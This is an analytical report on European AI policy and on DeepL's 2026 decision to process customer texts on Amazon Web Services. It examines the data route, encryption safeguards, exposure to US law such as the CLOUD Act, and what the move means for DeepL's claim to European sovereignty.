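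Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* takes a position between the two camps, arguing that simplification should mean more precise rules with clear responsibilities, not deregulation. Such rules would address the complaint about uncertainty, the strongest part of the industry case, without removing protections. They would also suit DeepL, which needs to know whether a translation counts as artificial text. But rules may not be the main obstacle. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also pointed to Europe's small AI industry and limited financing, and Kutylowski had put financing first at re:publica.

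### European models and public money

By autumn 2026 the debate had turned to whether Europe should build the most advanced models at all. In September von der Leyen said that Europeans need not develop frontier technology to gain the most from it. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal AI company Legora, said that starting a competitive frontier laboratory now was very unrealistic and wanted Europe to concentrate on using the technology. Both views appear in 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese summary of Politico's reporting.

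Kutylowski disagreed that Europe should give up on frontier AI. "We need our own models, and we need the whole value chain of AI", he told Politico, as quoted in Constantin's *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (2026). He gave the example of software engineering, where companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of salaries. If the models are American, that money goes to the United States.

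This is true, but a European company can still come out ahead if the model saves it more than it costs. That depends largely on how much the model's owner can charge. Competition and free models keep prices down today. Mensch, who took the same side as Kutylowski, argued that the owner of a closed model also decides which uses to allow and which versions to keep available, so a low price now offers little protection later. Both men sell European models and would profit if governments agreed with them, just as Legora profits from good models that others pay to develop. Training its own models for a narrow job, as DeepL does, may also be a cheaper option for a company than matching the most advanced models.

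On 18 November he joined the chief executives of ElevenLabs and Lovable, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and others in an open letter to EU leaders. The group calls itself The54, although IO+ counted 59 signatories in *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). The letter appeared shortly before a summit on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026).

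The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026) calls for a dedicated AI allocation in that budget, large enough to attract several times as much private investment. It also calls for new research institutes, yearly targets that heads of government would review, and investment in growing companies by pension funds and insurers. It asks for "binding simplification" of regulation and a single set of company rules across the EU. The chapter on simplification does not mention the AI Act, and it accepts that Europe must protect safety and fundamental rights. This position is milder than the Table.Media headline, though a letter with 59 signatories is bound to be a compromise.

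Europe's shortage of computing capacity helps to explain the request. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the EU had about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, against roughly 72% for the United States. In July the Commission launched a €30 billion plan for seven large AI computing centres, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure this year.

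The letter is hard to reconcile fully with what Kutylowski said at re:publica. He could reasonably argue that public money for computing centres and research differs from public money for a company that private investors have turned down. But the signatories also want governments to become major customers of European technology, and they want current EU IT budgets to go to European AI providers. That would help companies like DeepL directly, whether or not private investors would have backed them.

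Public investment could also create competitors for DeepL. A European consortium led by the Italian company Domyn is training a frontier model that will support all the EU's official languages and be available across Europe. If EU institutions are to favour European providers, they will have to decide what makes a provider European. That became harder to decide in DeepL's case in 2026, when the company chose to process customer data on Amazon's cloud.

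## Does DeepL's use of Amazon's cloud undermine its claim to European sovereignty?

DeepL used to promise paying customers that it would process their texts only on its own servers in Europe. Since 20 May 2026 it has also used Amazon Web Services (AWS), and by default it may send a German customer's text to the United States or Japan. The change weakens DeepL's claim to European sovereignty but does not destroy it. The company still controls its own models and keeps some of its own servers, and customers with the right contract can keep their data in Europe. But even those customers now depend partly on a company that has to obey American law.

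### What sovereignty means for a translation service

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a country, region or organisation to control the data, computers and software it depends on, and the law that applies to them. For a translation service, sovereignty depends on where the data is, who owns the machines, whose law the owner must obey and who controls the models. A service can be sovereign in some of these respects but not others. An Amazon data centre in Sweden stores data in Europe, for example, but American courts can give Amazon orders.

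Nobody in Europe is fully independent on all four. Alemanno (2026), in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency*, therefore defines sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies and shape their terms. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*, suggests a practical test of asking what it would cost to leave. Cornelißen argues that to a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is as much someone else's as one from San Francisco, except that a different law applies.

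DeepL's earlier position was strong by either standard. DeepL had its first supercomputer in Iceland and later expanded to Falun in Sweden, where in 2025 it installed a system built from Nvidia's GB200 chips to train its models. Europe Alternatives, a directory of European software, lists two Nvidia systems, Mercury and Arion. The chips were American and the buildings belonged to other companies, but DeepL ran the machines. The directory also lists DeepL's promise to process paying customers' translations only on its own infrastructure in the European Economic Area. Iceland is outside the EU but belongs to that area, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies there too.

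### What changed for customers

DeepL began including Amazon as a sub-processor in new contracts and renewals on 1 January 2026, according to its *Trust Center*, an online collection of security documents. It told existing customers by email in the spring. In EU data protection law, a sub-processor is a company that handles personal data for another company, which is itself handling the data for a customer. Customers' contracts are still with DeepL.

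Heise reported that DeepL treated silence as consent to the new terms. Customers who objected could keep their subscription only until the end of the current billing period, and no later than 31 December 2026. DeepL promised to keep their data on its own infrastructure until then.

By default, DeepL may process customers' texts in any of its regions, which are Stockholm, Oregon and Tokyo. A customer who wants to rule out Oregon and Tokyo needs data residency, a commitment to store and process data only in a named region. According to its help page, DeepL includes this in its Enterprise plan and offers it as an add-on to Team, Business and business API customers who buy through its sales staff rather than online. A small law firm that subscribed online therefore has to negotiate a different contract, accept processing in any of the three regions, or leave.

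On 23 April, DeepL (2026) was more generous in its public reply to the criticism. It offered to work with customers who have specific residency requirements so that their data "never leaves Europe". That offer holds true for large customers, but small customers can learn little from it about the conditions.

Free users were due to stay on DeepL's own servers in Iceland and Sweden. DeepL promises subscribers that it will not train its models on their texts, but it does not extend that promise to free users.

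### Following one contract through the system

Suppose a law firm in Munich pastes a confidential merger agreement into DeepL to translate it into English. DeepL's *Whitepaper zu Sicherheit und Datenresidenz* describes the route. Under the default settings, it looks like this:

1. The text leaves the lawyer's computer encrypted. It passes through Cloudflare, an American company that filters out attacks and, according to DeepL, cannot decrypt it.
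2. DeepL's load balancers, which distribute incoming requests among its servers, decrypt the text. DeepL encrypts it again when it travels between internal services.
3. A program checks the request and sends it to a translation engine, either on an Amazon server or on one of DeepL's own. The engine needs the actual words, so the contract is in plain text in that server's memory. The server may be in Oregon.
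4. The translation travels back encrypted. DeepL does not write pasted text or its translation to disk.
5. If the firm saves passages in a translation memory, a store of earlier translations for reuse, they stay there until the firm deletes them. DeepL encrypts the passages with one key and encrypts that key with another. Amazon's disks add a second layer of encryption, using Amazon's keys. In Oregon and Tokyo, DeepL's own keys are on Amazon's cloud as well.

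If the lawyer uploads the agreement as a file, DeepL encrypts it in two layers, which suggests that DeepL stores the file at least briefly.

With European data residency, the contract goes through the same steps but stays in Europe. The engine runs either on Amazon's servers in Stockholm or in DeepL's own data centre. DeepL keeps the keys to saved passages outside Amazon's cloud, and Amazon cannot read the copies on its disks without those keys. But the third step is unchanged, so an Amazon server may still hold the whole contract in plain text while translating it.

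DeepL's *Transfer Impact Assessment* (February 2026), which examines the legal risk of using Amazon, gives a narrower account. It describes processing in Frankfurt, with technical restrictions that keep the data in designated EU regions. The whitepaper gives Stockholm as the European region and reserves the right to use all regions for EU customers without the residency add-on. Processing data in Stockholm instead of Frankfurt makes little legal difference, but processing it in Oregon does matter. The assessment therefore covers a safer arrangement than the one a firm on the default terms has agreed to.

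### Why a European server does not settle the matter

The legal objection is that Amazon, as an American company, is subject to orders from American courts. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, lets American authorities order such a company to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. Storing data in Europe therefore does not by itself put it beyond the reach of US law, because Amazon still controls the servers.

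DeepL's own assessment lists the CLOUD Act as a remaining risk even for data in Frankfurt. It also lists Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which US agencies can request data from American companies for national security purposes.

European law offers only partial protection. The GDPR restricts disclosure to foreign authorities, so an American order for data could force Amazon to break either American or European law. Transfers to the United States also rely on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, under which the European Commission treats certified American companies as protecting data adequately. The European Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors, in 2015 and 2020, and a case about the current one is pending. If the current framework were struck down too, DeepL could use standard contractual clauses instead, but it would have to reassess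 the risk.

Other American providers face the same problem. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that the company could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain its customers' data (Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders, 2026, *'Europe is a digital colony'*). To address this problem, Amazon offers a separate service, the European Sovereign Cloud, where Amazon says nobody, including its own employees, can access customer data. That assurance does not help DeepL's customers much, because DeepL's whitepaper lists an ordinary Amazon region in Stockholm.

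Avoiding Amazon would not eliminate the risk either. DeepL has American customers and, since June, an office in San Francisco, so a US court might also claim authority over DeepL. But that order would at least go to the company the customer chose, whereas Amazon might be banned from telling DeepL about an order it received.

### What the safeguards can and cannot do

In its public reply, DeepL argued that Amazon "will not control or access customer data in any usable form". The company relies on several safeguards, each of which covers a different part of the route:

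| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption in transit | Outsiders reading the text on the network | Access after DeepL decrypts it for translation |
| No storage of pasted text | A later order uncovering the text | Access during translation, and anything the customer saves |
| DeepL's keys in Europe | Amazon reading saved passages from its disks | Text in a server's memory, and keys in Oregon and Tokyo |
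| The customer's own key | Use of saved passages after the customer withdraws the key | Dependence on Amazon's key service |
| Amazon's Nitro isolation system | Amazon employees looking into a running server | Flaws or later changes in a system that Amazon controls |
| European data residency | Processing in Oregon or Tokyo | American orders to Amazon |
| Amazon's promise to contest orders | Disclosure without a legal challenge | Disclosure under a final order |

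Not storing pasted text is probably the most useful of these measures. An engine holds the text only briefly, so a typical order for stored data would yield nothing. But an agency could also ask for help with continuing surveillance of future texts, and Amazon's Nitro system would then be the main technical barrier. In its assessment, DeepL says Nitro makes remote access "technically infeasible", yet earlier in the same document it gives possible remote access by Amazon's American staff as one reason to treat the arrangement as a data transfer. DeepL may have meant this as legal caution, but a customer would need to know which description to rely on.

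Customers who bring their own encryption key get less protection from Amazon than DeepL's claim of full control suggests. They can shut DeepL out of their saved passages, but the key comes from their AWS account, according to the whitepaper. A European customer who worries mainly about Amazon is better off leaving the keys with DeepL.

DeepL writes on its help page that it controls the encryption keys and Amazon does not, which is also too broad. According to the whitepaper, Amazon's own keys protect the disks, and DeepL keeps its keys outside Amazon's cloud only in Europe.

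The remaining risk is small for an ordinary product manual, and there is no public evidence that American authorities have obtained any DeepL customer's text. The risk matters more for a ministry, a defence supplier or a law firm whose client is in a dispute with the US government. In its assessment, DeepL advises customers to train their staff not to enter health data or sensitive personal data. That advice is sensible, but it is in tension with DeepL's public reply that it is trusted with data from the "most sensitive industries".

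None of these safeguards helps if Amazon has to stop serving European customers. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce briefly blocked foreign users' access to Anthropic's leading models, according to pb.pl's *Cyfrowa pętla na szyi Niemiec. USA mogą sparaliżować ich gospodarkę jednym kliknięciem* (2026). The block caused no losses, but it showed that Washington can cut off access quickly. DeepL is in a better position than companies that rent an American model, because it owns its models and still has European servers to run them on. It is not publicly known whether those servers could handle all its European customers.

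### Did DeepL have a choice?

The details of encryption did not matter to some customers. Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders quote one, apparently Jörg Weishaupt, since their article links to his LinkedIn post. He had preferred DeepL to every American-controlled service because it was a German company on German infrastructure under German law, and wrote that this reason "no longer exists". DeepL is still a German company, and its servers were never all in Germany. But DeepL replaced the simple guarantee he had relied on with one that takes a whitepaper to explain.

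Cristina Caffara, who chairs EuroStack, an initiative for independent European digital infrastructure, told Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders that DeepL was "on the wrong side of history" while other companies were leaving American cloud providers. She also dismissed the sovereign cloud services that Amazon and its rivals offer, because those companies remain subject to the CLOUD Act.

Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari, who work with the AI Now Institute, think such critics mistake economic pressure for a moral choice. In *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (2026), they point out that multinational customers want the same service everywhere and that DeepL cannot serve live speech worldwide from Sweden. Building its own data centres abroad would have meant taking on debt before a possible stock market listing. Companies can also buy DeepL through Amazon's online marketplace and run it within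 their existing Amazon systems. Kaltheuner and Saari conclude that no European provider could have offered all this.

The argument about delay is sound for distant customers. A signal needs at least 80 milliseconds to travel from Tokyo to Stockholm and back, and often takes two or three times as long over real cable routes. In a live conversation, this adds to the time the translation takes. But delay is no reason for a law firm in Munich to accept processing in Oregon. DeepL could have used Amazon in America and Asia and kept European customers on its own servers by default, as it still does for those who objected.

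DeepL still has reasons to pool the machines. It wants to cope with peaks in demand across time zones, and a shared pool needs less spare capacity than separate ones. In its whitepaper, DeepL also says that Amazon has more experience running powerful databases, which frees DeepL's engineers for other work. These savings are real, but they make the default terms a commercial decision as well as a response to pressure.

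Opinions also differ on whether Europe had an alternative to Amazon. Richard Van Anholt of the Dutch startup GLBNXT, which helps customers build AI applications on European infrastructure, told Leprince-Ringuet and Sraders that OVH in France and Hetzner in Germany have the necessary scale, though he conceded that using them takes much more development work. Benjamin Erhardt of the venture capital firm UVC Partners thought the move might hurt DeepL's "story" but did not blame the company. In his view, customers want a competitive product first and treat sovereignty as a bonus.

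Kaltheuner and Saari argue more broadly that the gap persists because the makers of the leading closed models distribute them through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together have 70% of Europe's cloud market. European clouds are left with open models, the largest of which need expensive chips that would sit idle until customers arrived. But customers stay away because the choice of models is poor. A model that Europe trains on publicly funded computers may therefore end up running on an American cloud.

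DeepL fits only part of this account. The obstacle was the lack of a European provider with enough suitable computers on three continents, not a lack of good models, since any European cloud could run DeepL's models if the company allowed it. Moving to Amazon also puts DeepL's closed models on a competitor's servers, since Amazon sells its own translation service. Kutylowski has kept those models unpublished partly so that companies like Amazon cannot adopt them, and he now relies on contracts and technical controls to protect them there.

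### Kutylowski's defence and the charge of Americanization

Kutylowski has said little in public about the decision. At a press event in April he said that DeepL was taking the necessary precautions to keep data within its "sovereign environment". The phrase is defensible if it means that DeepL controls the software and access rules, but misleading if customers take it to mean that DeepL owns the machines or that only European law applies to them.

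The decision also fits poorly with his later complaint that the money European companies spend on American models leaves Europe, because DeepL's payments to Amazon also leave Europe. Cornelißen reports that in the same debate, Mistral's Arthur Mensch put European companies' spending on American cloud and software providers at more than €260 billion a year. Kutylowski could answer that Amazon helps DeepL earn money abroad, which is a reasonable case for using it in Tokyo.

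In Germany the move coincided with complaints that Kutylowski was "Americanizing" the company. Handelsblatt reported that managers from companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce had brought in a Silicon Valley style of work, and former sales staff described constant pressure for results. DeepL rejected poor results from internal staff surveys as one-sided, and Kutylowski defended new people and structures as normal for a fast-growing startup. This is mainly a dispute about working conditions. Having American managers and part-owners does not give American authorities access to a customer's contract. But DeepL's wish to grow worldwide and its preparations for a New York listing may explain both the management changes and the Amazon contract.

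### Developments since the summer

Customers can now store more text with DeepL. In September 2026 DeepL added a section on stored language assets to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), covering glossaries, style guides and translation memories. DeepL's promise not to store pasted text therefore covers less of what a heavy user gives it, and the location of the keys matters more.

There is no public figure for how many customers have left. DeepL's total of 200,000 business customers is unchanged, but new customers could have replaced any who left. Some customers who objected can stay until the end of December, so the full effect would not be visible yet. No data protection authority is known to have ruled on the change.

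Some large companies are moving the other way. In July Airbus announced that it would move 70 critical applications from Amazon to the French provider Scaleway to shield sensitive data from US law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud*). This supports Caffara's view that European clouds can handle demanding work, but it does not show that Scaleway could have replaced Amazon for DeepL, which needs to translate live speech for customers in Asia and America as well.

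France and Germany set out a common understanding of digital sovereignty in BMDS's *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026), which Germany's digital ministry published in June to guide EU legislation. The Commission presented a technological sovereignty package the same month, but its plans for sovereign clouds leave room for American companies, as Ströbele Romero wrote in November in *Die EU sucht die digitale Souveränität* (2026). If that remains the case, DeepL may be able to sell to public authorities with its present arrangement. If governments exclude American companies, DeepL will need to offer public authorities a service that doesn't use Amazon, and its remaining European servers will become more valuable.

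DeepL still uses European sovereignty in its marketing. On 2 December it was promoting an article titled "Building for Europe's sovereignty needs" on its home page, alongside its offer on Amazon's marketplace.
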